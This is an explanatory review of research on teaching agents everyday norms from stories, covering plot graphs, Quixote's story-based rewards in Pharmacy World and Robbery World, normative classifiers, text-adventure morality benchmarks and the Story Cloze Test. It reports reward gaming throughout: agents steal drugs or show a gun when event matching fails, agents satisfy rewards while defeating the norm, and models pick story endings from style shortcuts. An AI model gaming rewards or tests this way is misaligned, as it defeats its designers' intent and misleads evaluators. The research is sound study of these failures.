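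The program then has to recognise that "John orders food" and "Mary orders a burger" describe the same event. It compares the grammar of the two sentences and looks up how closely related their words are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. It also considers how far through the story each sentence comes, because almost identical wording can describe different events. At a cinema, for example, people may queue once for tickets and again for popcorn. The program groups sentences that are similar enough into clusters, and each cluster becomes an event.

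Next, the program works out the order of events. The following invented example uses five stories about a fast-food restaurant and assumes the program has already clustered the sentences correctly.

| Writer | Events in the order told |
|---|---|
| Ann | queue, choose, order, pay, sit down |
| Ben | choose, queue, order, pay, sit down |
| Cal | queue, choose, pay, order, sit down |
| Dee | choose, order, drive to window, pay |
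| Eve | choose, order, drive to window, pay |

For each pair of events, the program counts the stories that contain both (*n*) and those in which the first comes before the second (*k*). *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, a companion paper by Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, takes *k*/*n* as the probability that this order is right. It also calculates a confidence, *n*/(*n* + *s*), which is low when few stories contain both events. The researcher chooses the value of *s*. Suppose *s* is 2, and the program keeps an order only if its probability is at least 0.7 and its confidence at least 0.4.

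| Possible order | *n* | *k* | Probability | Confidence | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue before choose | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | No |
| Queue before order | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Choose before order | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Order before pay | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Order before window | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Window before pay | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Pay before sit down | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
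| Queue before window | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | No |
| Sit down before window | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | No |

The six remaining pairs, such as choosing before paying, follow from the orders in the table. The program still learns that customers usually order before they pay, even though Cal described paying first. Queuing and choosing stay unordered, which seems right because people can read the menu while they queue. If one writer had mentioned spilling a drink, every pair involving the spill would have had a confidence of 1/3 at most, and the program would have dropped them.

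High thresholds also discard some correct orders, so the program tries to restore them. It compares how far apart two events usually are in the stories with how far apart they are in the graph. If the graph puts them much too close together, the program looks for a discarded order that would widen the gap, and restores it if the graph as a whole then fits the stories better.

The program still has to identify which events exclude each other. Otherwise, it could produce a story in which a customer queues at the counter, orders, drives to the window, pays and sits down at a table. The 2012 version had this problem because it mixed drive-through visits with visits on foot. Li and colleagues suggested using mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one event happened helps predict whether another did. In the example, the customers who went to the window were exactly those who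 didn't queue, so the mutual information between the two events is as high as it can be. It is just as high between queuing and sitting down, which always occur together, so the program also has to check whether two events tend to occur together or exclude each other.

Five stories are too few to be sure of this. If three writers mention the queue and two mention the window, there is a 1 in 10 chance that no story mentions both, even if the two events are unrelated. With 30 stories in the same proportions, the chance would be about 1 in 86 million.

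In symbols, a complete plot graph is a triple (*E*, *P*, *M*) of events, ordering constraints and exclusions. In the example:

- *E* contains queue, choose, order, pay, sit down and drive to window.
- *P* contains the six orders that the program kept in the table.
- *M* contains queue with window, and sit down with window.

If a customer does everything the exclusions allow, this graph permits two visits on foot, which differ in whether the customer queues or chooses first, and one visit by car. It doesn't permit Cal's visit. Riedl and Harrison's program Quixote later turned graphs of this kind into rewards for an agent.

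### Accuracy on fast food and a cinema date

Li and colleagues tried their method on 30 stories about fast-food restaurants and 68 about taking a date to the cinema. They sorted the sentences into events by hand and compared the program's clusters with their own. Precision here is roughly the share of the program's groupings that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct groupings that the program found.

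| Situation | Events when sorted by hand | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 21 | 88% | 69% |
| Cinema date | 56 | 84% | 59% |

The program, which was set to be cautious, was fairly reliable when it grouped sentences together but missed many groupings. It did worse on the cinema stories, which were longer and used more varied language. Some also contained events that appeared in hardly any others, such as Sally slapping John.

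As a test of the orders, 144 recruited workers judged pairs of events from the cinema graph. For each pair, they could choose which event was more likely to come first or say they couldn't tell.

| What the graph had learned | Pairs tested | Agreement with workers | Agreement where workers were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event comes before the other | 30 | 70% | 100% (about 12 pairs) |
| No fixed order | 29 | 28% | 20% (about 5 pairs) |
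| Both kinds together | 59 | 53% | 76% (about 17 pairs) |

Workers usually agreed with the program when it had learned an order for two events. When it had learned that there was no fixed order, they agreed only 28% of the time, less than the third expected from random answers. The wording of the question may explain part of this, since someone can think that one event is more likely to come first and still accept that the reverse is possible. But the program was also missing some real orders. Li and colleagues blamed the beginnings and ends of the stories, since writers started and stopped at different points. Leaving those events out raised agreement on unordered pairs from 28% to 33% but lowered agreement on ordered pairs from 70% to 60%, so overall agreement fell slightly.

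These figures also overstate how well the system would have done on its own. The workers checked a graph built from clusters that the researchers had sorted by hand, so the test measured the ordering step without the clustering step's mistakes. The workers checked only the graph for the cinema date, not the one for the restaurant.

The cinema graph also shows how easily a program can confuse what is usual with what is acceptable. Li and colleagues hoped that a system could learn when it is okay for a boy to hold a girl's hand or try to kiss her. Kissing appeared in about 10% of the stories, often enough to be included in the graph, while the slap was too rare. The graph records roughly when a kiss tends to happen but not whether Sally wants one, which is more important. A slap may be the only sign in the stories that she didn't want to be kissed.

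### Stories about a bank robbery

The program can also generate stories from a plot graph by picking events and putting them in an order the graph permits. It can make a story more typical by choosing common events, or more unusual by including a rare event or leaving out an expected one.

In the 2013 evaluation, judges edited stories the program had generated about a bank robbery, so their changes gave some indication of what was wrong. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* reports that the program's stories were comparable in quality to simple ones by untrained people. The program had no knowledge of bank robberies until it received the workers' accounts, so the result is good evidence that the method can handle a new subject without a programmer writing rules for it.

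The standard was not very high, though, because the program was competing with plain stories by amateurs, the same kind it had learned from. A robbery is also an odd test of common sense, since most of the writers presumably knew about robberies from films rather than experience. A graph of their stories would mainly describe how robberies go in films, which is fine for writing fiction but not much of a guide to real bank robberies.

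### Coverage, cost and transfer

SAM and Scheherazade both worked, but each in only a few situations that its builders had chosen. SAM had three everyday scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and its restaurant script ran to about 64,000 characters without covering McDonald's. Li and colleagues covered that case with Scheherazade in 2012, but they reported graphs for only two situations, and the program had more difficulty with the one that involved more social interaction. Those two results are too few to predict how it would handle an argument between neighbours.

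At $0.60 a story, the 30 restaurant stories would have cost about $18 and the 68 cinema stories about $41, before the extra cost of sorting the sentences by hand. Li and colleagues proposed paying workers to correct the program's clusters, and they mention another group that had spent $110 on several rounds of crowd work for a single script. If correcting the clusters cost about the same, each graph would cost about $130 to $150, and a thousand would cost up to $150,000. That is probably cheaper than paying programmers to write a thousand scripts.

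Knowledge from one graph also doesn't transfer easily to another. On a date at the cinema, people buy tickets before they show them because they have to. They buy popcorn before they find their seats because cinemas usually sell it on the way in. The plot graph represents both facts in the same way, as one event coming before another. Li and colleagues noticed this, but argued that order in a story is still a reasonable clue to cause because storytellers leave out events that don't matter. They suggested asking workers what would happen if an event had not taken place. Without those answers, a program in a cinema where staff bring popcorn to the seats could not determine which of the two rules was safe to ignore.

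## Experiments with simulated agents rewarded for following stories

A plot graph lists what people usually do, but it affects an agent's behaviour only once researchers connect it to the agent's rewards or to the way the agent chooses actions. They have tried this in simulated worlds, where an agent can try actions such as robbing a pharmacy thousands of times without harming anyone.

### How Quixote turns stories into rewards

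Harrison and Riedl's program Quixote starts with a set of stories about one situation and uses Li and colleagues' method to turn them into plots. Each plot is a sequence of events that the stories support, and each event is a cluster of similar sentences.

Quixote then has to match these events with actions, because the people who wrote the stories did not know which actions the simulated world would offer. Each action has a short label in English. Quixote converts every word into a vector (a list of numbers) using word2vec, a tool that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. It adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and each label, and calculates the average cosine similarity between an event's sentences and a label:

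sim(*E*, *A*) = (1/*n*) × [cos(*e*₁, *A*) + cos(*e*₂, *A*) + … + cos(*e*ₙ, *A*)]

Here *E* is the event, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the vectors of its *n* sentences, and *A* is the vector of the action label. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if an event contains three sentences about John leaving a bank, and their cosines with the label "John exits the bank" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the similarity is 0.8. If the similarity is above a threshold the researcher chooses, the action counts as a way to complete the event. Quixote removes any event that matches no action.

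Adding up the vectors discards word order, so "Sally gives John the money" and "John gives Sally the money" get the same vector, even though who gives the money to whom matters in a bank robbery.

Next, Quixote arranges the plots in a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root to a tip is one plot. For example, the fast-food plot graph in the previous section allowed three visits:

- queue, choose, order, pay, sit down
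- choose, queue, order, pay, sit down
- choose, order, drive to window, pay

The tree starts with two branches, one for queuing first and one for choosing first. The second branch splits again after choosing, because a customer on foot then queues while a customer in a car orders. The tree has 13 nodes, not counting the root.

The agent earns a reward when it takes an action that matches one of the next events in the tree, and its position in the tree then moves to that event. It loses a point for any other action, but it can take whatever actions it needs between two events. The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state.

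### Why the agent has to track its place in the plot

Q-learning assumes that the reward for an action depends only on the action and the current state, but in a story it also depends on what has already happened. For example, entering a restaurant advances the plot the first time but not the fifth.

Suppose the plot is enter, order, eat, pay, leave, and each event earns 2 points. As in one of Harrison and Riedl's experiments, a reward loses 10% of its value for every step the agent has to wait. If the state records only where the customer is, entering and leaving always earn 2 points each. Going in and out of the door forever is then worth

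2 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20

Completing the plot is worth only

2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 8.2

The agent would therefore never eat. Quixote prevents this by including the position in the tree in the state. Once the customer has entered, the next rewarded event is ordering, and entering again loses the agent a point.

The drawback is that the agent has to learn what to do in each place separately for each position in the tree, so the number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

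### Buying or stealing in Pharmacy World

In *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016), Harrison and Riedl first tried the method in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home a strong drug or, failing that, a weak one. It can buy the strong drug if it has money and a prescription, but a medical examination fails to produce a prescription 25% of the time. It can also steal. Stealing takes fewer actions, so they expected an agent rewarded only for getting the drug to steal it.

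The researchers wrote the plot graph and matched its events to actions by hand. The graph allowed 213 plots, which made a tree of 827 nodes. Each new event earned the agent 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contained it, so common events earned more. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug.

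Harrison, Riedl and their colleague Siddhartha Banerjee then showed pairs of replays to 83 people and asked which agent acted more like a human. Each pair included the Quixote agent and either a baseline agent rewarded only for coming home with a drug or an agent programmed to copy what most of three human players had done. The participants made 199 comparisons.

| Examinations that failed | Compared with | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equal |
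|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| First | Baseline | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Both | Baseline | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| None | Human copy | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| First | Human copy | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both | Human copy | 8 | 20 | 5 |

People clearly preferred the Quixote agent to the baseline, but they usually preferred the human copy to the Quixote agent. When no examination failed, the Quixote agent and the human copy did the same things, but 12 of 33 people still chose one over the other, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

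When the first examination failed, the human copy kept trying to get a prescription before it did anything else. The Quixote agent went to the bank between attempts because that was more efficient. The plots allowed either order, but people seem to expect someone to finish one errand before starting another.

The question was also about how humanlike the agents were, which isn't the same as how acceptable their behaviour was. People rob pharmacies too.

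Removing single events from the tree, as would happen if Quixote failed to match an event with an action, usually left the agent's behaviour acceptable. More worryingly, the agent went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drug or buying the weak drug. The reward function had never penalised theft specifically, and the agent had avoided it only because buying earned more reward.

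A wrong match could have the same effect. With automatic matching, the event "buy strong drugs" matched both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, which amounts to stealing them. Purchasing requires the agent to ask first, which loses it 1 point. Suppose each match earns 10 points multiplied by its word-similarity score, which is 0.85 for purchasing and 0.80 for picking up. Purchasing then earns 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 points and picking up earns 8, so the agent steals. With a slightly higher score for purchasing, such as 0.95, the agent would buy the drugs instead.

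### Robbery World and the matching threshold

Robbery World simulates a bank with a robber called John, a teller called Sally and the police. A single learned policy selects all the characters' actions, one at a time, from 97 possibilities. Harrison and Riedl used 60 stories written by online workers. After cleaning, these produced about 350,000 plots, most of which were small variations in the order of events. They trained the agent for 500,000 episodes in each experiment.

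Harrison and Riedl first trained the agent without stories. When it earned a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When it earned a reward for John leaving with the money, he entered, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. Both behaviours were efficient, but neither was much like a story about a robbery. Neither met Harrison and Riedl's test for consistency, which required the completed events to form one of the training plots.

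With perfect matching, done by hand, the agent's behaviour was consistent. Harrison and Riedl then had Quixote do the matching at three thresholds.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in tree | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Followed a plot without any police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as with perfect matching |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Followed a plot, but with odd actions |

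When the threshold is higher, Quixote removes more events, so plots that differed only in those events become identical and fewer plots remain. At 0.8, no police action matched any event in the stories, so the police disappeared.

At 0.7, Quixote found no match for Sally taking the money out of the register or for the police arriving. The agent included both events anyway, presumably because it could not reach later rewards without them. This is good evidence for Harrison and Riedl's claim that an agent can fill in steps that a story leaves out, at least when those steps are necessary in the agent's world.

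At a threshold of 0.6, Quixote made wrong matches. For example, no available action corresponds to "John sees Sally", but an action still scored above the threshold. The agent ended up completing many different plot events by having John show Sally his gun.

All three agents, including the one with the gun, passed the consistency test. The test can't detect bad matches because it uses the same matches as the reward. Harrison and Riedl had to look at the agents' actions to see that something had gone wrong.

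*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that follow norms, describes the more general problem. It argues that methods that build norms into rewards tend to assume agents will comply in good faith, but agents often find ways to earn the reward while defeating the purpose of the norm.

### Story Shaping with a single story

Quixote needs dozens of stories about each situation, but *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs only one, written by a person or a language model such as ChatGPT.

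The method represents the story as a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). As the agent plays a text game, it builds a second graph of the game world, partly by having a language model answer questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" When the agent adds a fact to this graph that is also in the story's graph, it earns extra reward. The total reward at each step is:

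*r*′ = *r* + *αnρ* + *βr*ₑ

*r* is the game's own reward, *n* is the number of new facts that match the story, and *ρ* is the reward for each match. The last term, *r*ₑ, rewards the agent for discovering facts it has never recorded. The weights *α* and *β* set how much the story and exploration count.

Only facts that are new in the current game earn the story reward, so the agent gains nothing by drinking coffee repeatedly. This solves the problem of repeated events without using a tree. But the story's graph doesn't record the order of events, so an agent would earn just as much for trying on clothes after buying them as before, unless the game prevented it.

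Peng and colleagues tested the method in three games about everyday routines. They used an existing agent, Q*BERT, as the baseline and trained a second copy with a story written by a person.

| Game | Average steps, with story | Average steps, without | Raters who saw more common sense with story | Raters who saw more without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to work | 16.30 | 7.25 | 64% | 9% |
| Buying clothes | 12.35 | 6.30 | 67% | 8% |
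| Seeing a doctor | 19.15 | 14.30 | 54% | 23% |

The remaining raters saw no difference. Both agents won 100% of their runs in the first two games and 95% in the third. The story-trained agent took longer because it did things the game didn't require, such as having breakfast.

Peng and colleagues also reported a "commonsense score", which rose from 0.40 to 3.90 in the first game. This score is the same story reward the agent was trained to earn, so the rise shows that training worked but not that the agent had common sense. The human ratings are better evidence, though they came from about a dozen people per game, and the result for seeing a doctor was not statistically significant. Raters found neither agent's behaviour clearly easier to understand.

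ChatGPT's stories mentioned things that didn't exist in the games, such as a mall directory in the shopping game. The shopping agent still examined the clothes and tried them on before paying, while the baseline paid without looking at them. Agents trained on these stories won every test game, and 62.5% of raters saw more common sense in the shopping agent, against 25% for the baseline. A story written by a language model can therefore supply a useful reward even if the model has no experience of the game.

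The method works just as well when the characters are bad role models. In a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues trained a different agent, KG-A2C, on stories about a thief, a thug, a bum and an adventurer. Raters saw two agents and were told which character to look for. Between 58% and 73% picked the right agent, while 12% to 24% picked the wrong one.

### Adding a normative prior

A story about shopping is little use to an agent that works in a post office. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) tried to get around this in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* with a classifier trained on a children's comic about a well-behaved boy and a badly behaved one. Given a description of an action in any setting, the classifier gives it one score for how normative it seems (*N*) and another for how non-normative it seems (*U*).

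They tried three ways of using these scores:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by *N*.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by *N* − *U*.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone, but multiplies the agent's preference score for each action by *N* − *U* just before it chooses. Researchers call this kind of adjustment policy shaping.

For example, suppose a post office clerk has a preference score of 3 for stamping a form and 2 for helping a customer. By the standard formula for turning such scores into probabilities, it would stamp 73% of the time. If *N* − *U* is 0.5 for stamping and 1.5 for helping, the new scores are 1.5 and 3, and it would help 82% of the time. Oddly, the rescoring formula as printed can also make an action attractive when both the agent and the classifier rate it badly. A preference score of −2 and an *N* − *U* of −1 give a new score of +2.

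Al Nahian and colleagues compared the three agents with one trained on task reward alone. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robbers, or take the longer route of doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. All the agents learned to finish the task with the maximum reward. The one trained on task reward alone favoured violence because it was quicker. GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful route almost every time, while GG-shaped favoured it less consistently.

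This ranking reversed in Clerk World, where the agent's task is to find and stamp forms. Each time the agent helps someone, it loses the chance to be rewarded for one of the forms. GG-pos and GG-mix learned to help almost nobody. GG-shaped helped far more often, but its task score was only about 40% of the highest any agent achieved.

One likely reason is that helping earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by a high score for kindness still gives zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because GG-pos chose normative actions about 40% of the time in a third simulated world, a playground where it lost nothing by doing so.

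The 40% score in Clerk World depends on the penalty the designers attached to helping, so it doesn't show how much good manners would lower an agent's score in general. The designers could also have weakened the classifier's influence to get more forms stamped. Whether the agent struck a good balance between helping and stamping forms depends on the post office. A manager with a long queue of customers, for example, might prefer GG-shaped to a clerk who ignores them.

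The classifier was poor at assessing the actions in these worlds. Al Nahian and colleagues had online workers describe each action in several ways, partly to keep their own wording from influencing the results. Averaged over the descriptions, the classifier's confidence that shooting the robbers was normative was 0.32, against 0.29 that it was not. For going north, the figures were 0.27 and 0.31, so the classifier rated shooting the robbers as slightly more normative than going north. With one set of descriptions, the GG-mix agent in Superhero World switched from mostly peaceful behaviour to a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour, although the actions themselves were the same.

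### Moral priors in text adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a much larger test from 25 commercial text adventures of the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling whatever was morally significant. Each label records whether an action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where theft scores 2 and murder scores 3.

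The labels showed that the games often reward bad behaviour. In expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent that learns only from the score therefore has an incentive to steal.

Hendrycks and colleagues started with an existing agent, CALM, which uses a language model to suggest actions and Q-learning to choose among them. They added a classifier trained on human judgements of short everyday scenarios, and called the resulting agent CMPS. If the classifier rates an action's immorality above a threshold, the agent's estimate of the action's value drops by 10 points, which effectively bans the action. CMPS had an immorality score of 1.90, compared with 3.13 for CALM. This is a reduction of 39%, though the paper's text gives 64%. CMPS completed almost as much of the games as CALM did (3.64% against 3.68%).

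Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting half a point from the reward for immoral actions instead of banning them. This was less effective, with a score of 2.15. Much of the difficulty was in recognising immoral actions. When they replaced the classifier with the games' own labels, the ban cut the score to 0.13. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions. During the games it was given only the proposed action, without the situation, so it couldn't distinguish taking a lamp from an abandoned house from taking one out of somebody's hands.

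Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the moral judgement earlier in the process. Their agent, GALAD, relies on Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Delphi has 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so running it at every step of every game would have taken too much computation. Instead, they used it to train a model about a hundredth of the size to suggest actions.

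The small model learned from records of other text games. Delphi estimated the probability that each recorded action was bad in its context, and training weighted the action in proportion to one minus that probability. An action with a 90% chance of being bad counted a tenth as much as one that was certainly fine. The resulting model rarely suggested bad actions, so the agent rarely had to reject any.

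Ammanabrolu and colleagues reran the earlier agents for comparison but ignored how serious each harm was, so their scores are not comparable with those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Agent | Harm score | Game completed | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (no moral model) | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| CMPS with GALAD's game records | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
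| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD trained to favour bad actions | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus the games' own labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

The headline result was that GALAD did 25% less harm than CMPS per percentage point of the game completed. Its total harm was 15% lower. But GALAD's additional game records seem to encourage harmful behaviour, since they raised the harm score of CMPS from 1.48 to 2.16. GALAD did 42% less total harm than the CMPS agent with the same records. This comparison is fairer, but it can't isolate the effect of filtering suggestions because GALAD also had a much larger moral model to learn from.

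GALAD's results suggest that an agent doesn't always have to sacrifice performance to behave better. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that marking down actions during play forces the agent to pursue two goals at once, whereas an agent given better suggestions can concentrate on the game. But the designers of Clerk World made every act of help reduce the agent's performance, so no method could have avoided the trade-off there.

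These agents completed less than 4% of the games on average, even though the researchers started many runs partway through. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, an expert who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12, because some of the puzzles require bad behaviour. The results don't show how an agent capable of finishing the games would handle those puzzles.

### Later work with stated norms

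In some recent work, researchers state norms in advance, without a story, and reward agents for following them. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained two agents in a simulated encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One earned only the task reward, while the other also earned rewards for making outcomes predictable, aligning its values with the other party's and taking account of who had the advantage.

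According to *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, the second agent performed about as well as a language model that reasoned from the same principles, while the first did not. This suggests that task reward alone was not enough for the coordination. The method still has the older problem of writing norms by hand, since somebody had to identify the three principles and decide how to measure them.

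Another approach uses language models as the agents. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a framework for making these agents comply with social norms. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful candidates and varies them.

### Limits of the simulated worlds

Most of these worlds are tiny. Al Nahian and colleagues' three worlds had 12 locations in total, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose own games had 1,838. The smaller worlds also gave the agent a list of permitted actions at every step. A robot in a real pharmacy would have no such list, and could offend people in ways that no designer had anticipated.

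The measurements also depend on labels that researchers assigned by hand. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if it wasn't needed for the shortest solution and didn't make the agent fail. Taken literally, that rule would count annoying a teammate as normative. Students labelled the text adventures more carefully, but they worked from the source code and didn't consider what had happened earlier in the game. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed 210 of the labelled situations to online workers, the workers agreed with the label's judgement of good or bad 67% of the time, but with every part of the label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time.

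A deeper limit of Quixote and Story Shaping is that they reward the agent for matching what happened in a story without representing why the characters did it. Suppose the pharmacy starts giving the drug away for free. A person would skip the bank, because they only needed to go there to get money for the drug. The Quixote agent would still go, because withdrawing money is a rewarded event in its tree. If the bank were closed, the agent could not work out that it could go straight to the pharmacy and ask for the drug.

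## Tests of what models learn about everyday events from stories

Testing a language model is easier than building a simulated world for an agent. A researcher gives the model a story and a question, so the tests can cover thousands of everyday situations instead of one pharmacy. But it is hard to make sure that the model can't find the answer some other way.

### The Story Cloze Test

For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) collected 49,255 five-sentence stories, called ROCStories, from 932 online workers, who were paid about 26 cents a story. Workers could write about anything, but the story had to be realistic, with a clear beginning and end and something happening in between. The last requirement makes some reporting bias likely, since an uneventful trip to the supermarket would not qualify. In one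 sample story given to workers, a hurricane washes away a family's beach house.

To make the test, the researchers showed workers the first four sentences of a story and asked for two new endings, one right and one wrong. Both had to involve a character from the story and make sense on their own. An invented item might look like this:

- **Story:** Omar baked a cake for his sister's birthday. He left it on the kitchen table to cool. His dog was asleep under the table. When Omar came back, the plate was empty.
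- **Right ending:** Omar went out to buy another cake.
- **Wrong ending:** Omar put candles on the cake and lit them.

To choose the right ending, a model has to infer that an empty plate means there is no cake to put candles on. Three more workers then rated each completed story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept an item only if all three found the story coherent with the right ending and none found it coherent with the wrong one, which left 3,742 of 13,500 items. They reported human accuracy of 100%, but they had already removed every item on which people disagreed.

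They also tried several simple methods, such as choosing the ending that shared more words with the story or matched its mood. Most did little better than guessing, and the best method they tried, a neural network, scored 58.5%. They concluded that any model that scored high would have some deeper understanding of stories.

### Choosing an ending without the story

Less than a year later, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) reported a score of 72.4% for a program that did not use the first four sentences. It used only the style of the endings: their length, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and sequences of four characters. Right endings were slightly longer than wrong ones (8.75 words against 8.47) and contained more pronouns. Wrong endings contained more negative words, such as "hates". If the wrong ending to Omar's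 story had been "Omar hates birthdays", the program could probably have rejected it without any information about the cake.

The same worker wrote both endings of each item, which ruled out differences between writers. But writing a deliberately wrong ending is a different task from finishing a story properly, and it seems to change how people write.

Schwartz and colleagues also tested a small language model that did read the story. When it chose the ending with the higher probability given the story, it scored only 55%, because some sentences are more probable than others whatever comes before them. It did better, at 67.7%, when it chose the ending with the higher value of

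*p*(ending | story) ÷ *p*(ending)

Suppose the candles ending has a probability of 4 in a billion after Omar's story and 2 in a billion without it, while the bakery ending has a probability of 3 in a billion after the story and 0.3 in a billion without it. The first rule picks the candles, but the second picks the bakery because the story makes that ending ten times as probable and the candles ending only twice as probable. Adding these probabilities to the style features raised the score to 75.2%, the best published result at the time.

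Style is probably only part of the explanation. According to *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018), people who haven't read the story can pick the right ending 78% of the time. Some wrong endings presumably describe things that people rarely do in any story.

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) analysed these giveaways and rebuilt the test with new endings designed to reduce them. The top model on the original test did worse on the new one. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) then tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on both versions.

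| Version | Endings only | With the story | Gain from the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.6% | 89.2% | 8.6 points |
| Rebuilt | 69.1% | 82.0% | 12.9 points |

BERT scored 89.2% on the original test, but this is less impressive given that it could score 80.6% from the endings alone. The rebuilt test lowered both scores and widened the gap between them, so it is a better test of whether a model uses the story. Even so, BERT scored 69.1% without the story, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

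By 2020 the original test no longer distinguished well between the best models. Cui and colleagues had reached 90.1% by adding a component that compared the two endings, but their model answered about 17 more of the 1,871 test items correctly than BERT alone. *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models* (2020) put the best scores at over 90%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 83.2% with no examples and 87.7% with 70 examples in its prompt, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

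The researchers who built the test had looked for shortcuts but missed this one. A model's total score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its score when part of the question is hidden.

### Training with and without fiction

A test score also can't show where a model's knowledge came from. To find out what stories contribute, researchers have to train models with and without them.

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two copies of BERT on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia with a quarter of the text replaced by novels. They then hid words in articles and novels that neither model had seen, and counted how often each model guessed the missing word.

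| Test text | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Each model did better on the kind of text it had been trained on more. But the model trained on novels was also better at predicting certain words in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "she", "know", "want", "could" and "something". It was worse at predicting some first names, such as "Michelle". Roland and So take the improvement on pronouns as evidence that novels help a model keep track of who is who through a text.

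That seems reasonable, but correctly guessing that "she" fits a gap doesn't show that a model can explain why she left the restaurant without paying. Roland and So also did not train a third model on, say, conversation transcripts, so the benefit might come from dialogue in general and have little to do with fiction.

A comparison of Norwegian models was less favourable to fiction. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding newspapers to the training text raised average scores by 6.37%, and nonfiction books by 3.22%. Fiction was the only addition that lowered them, by 1.40%, although it made the model's writing more varied. These averages cover several skills, so fiction could still have helped the model learn about everyday events.

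### Very small models trained only on stories

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained models only on stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words that a typical three-year-old would understand. Asking for stories without further instructions produced very repetitive ones, so each request included three random words, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and often asked for a feature such as a bad ending.

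The TinyStories models were very small, but they could write several paragraphs of coherent story. In one example, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the continuation from a model with 28 million parameters, the soup is too bitter, and Tom apologises and fetches some bread and cheese. In the continuation from GPT2-XL, a general model with 1.5 billion parameters, Tom says that soup should be "fresh like your daughter". A TinyStories model with 2.5 million parameters completed "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went" with "to bed", while GPT2-XL completed it with "outside".

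The smallest models had trouble when the answer depended on an earlier detail. In another prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother refuses to let her have a dog, so "instead" she asks for something else. The model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

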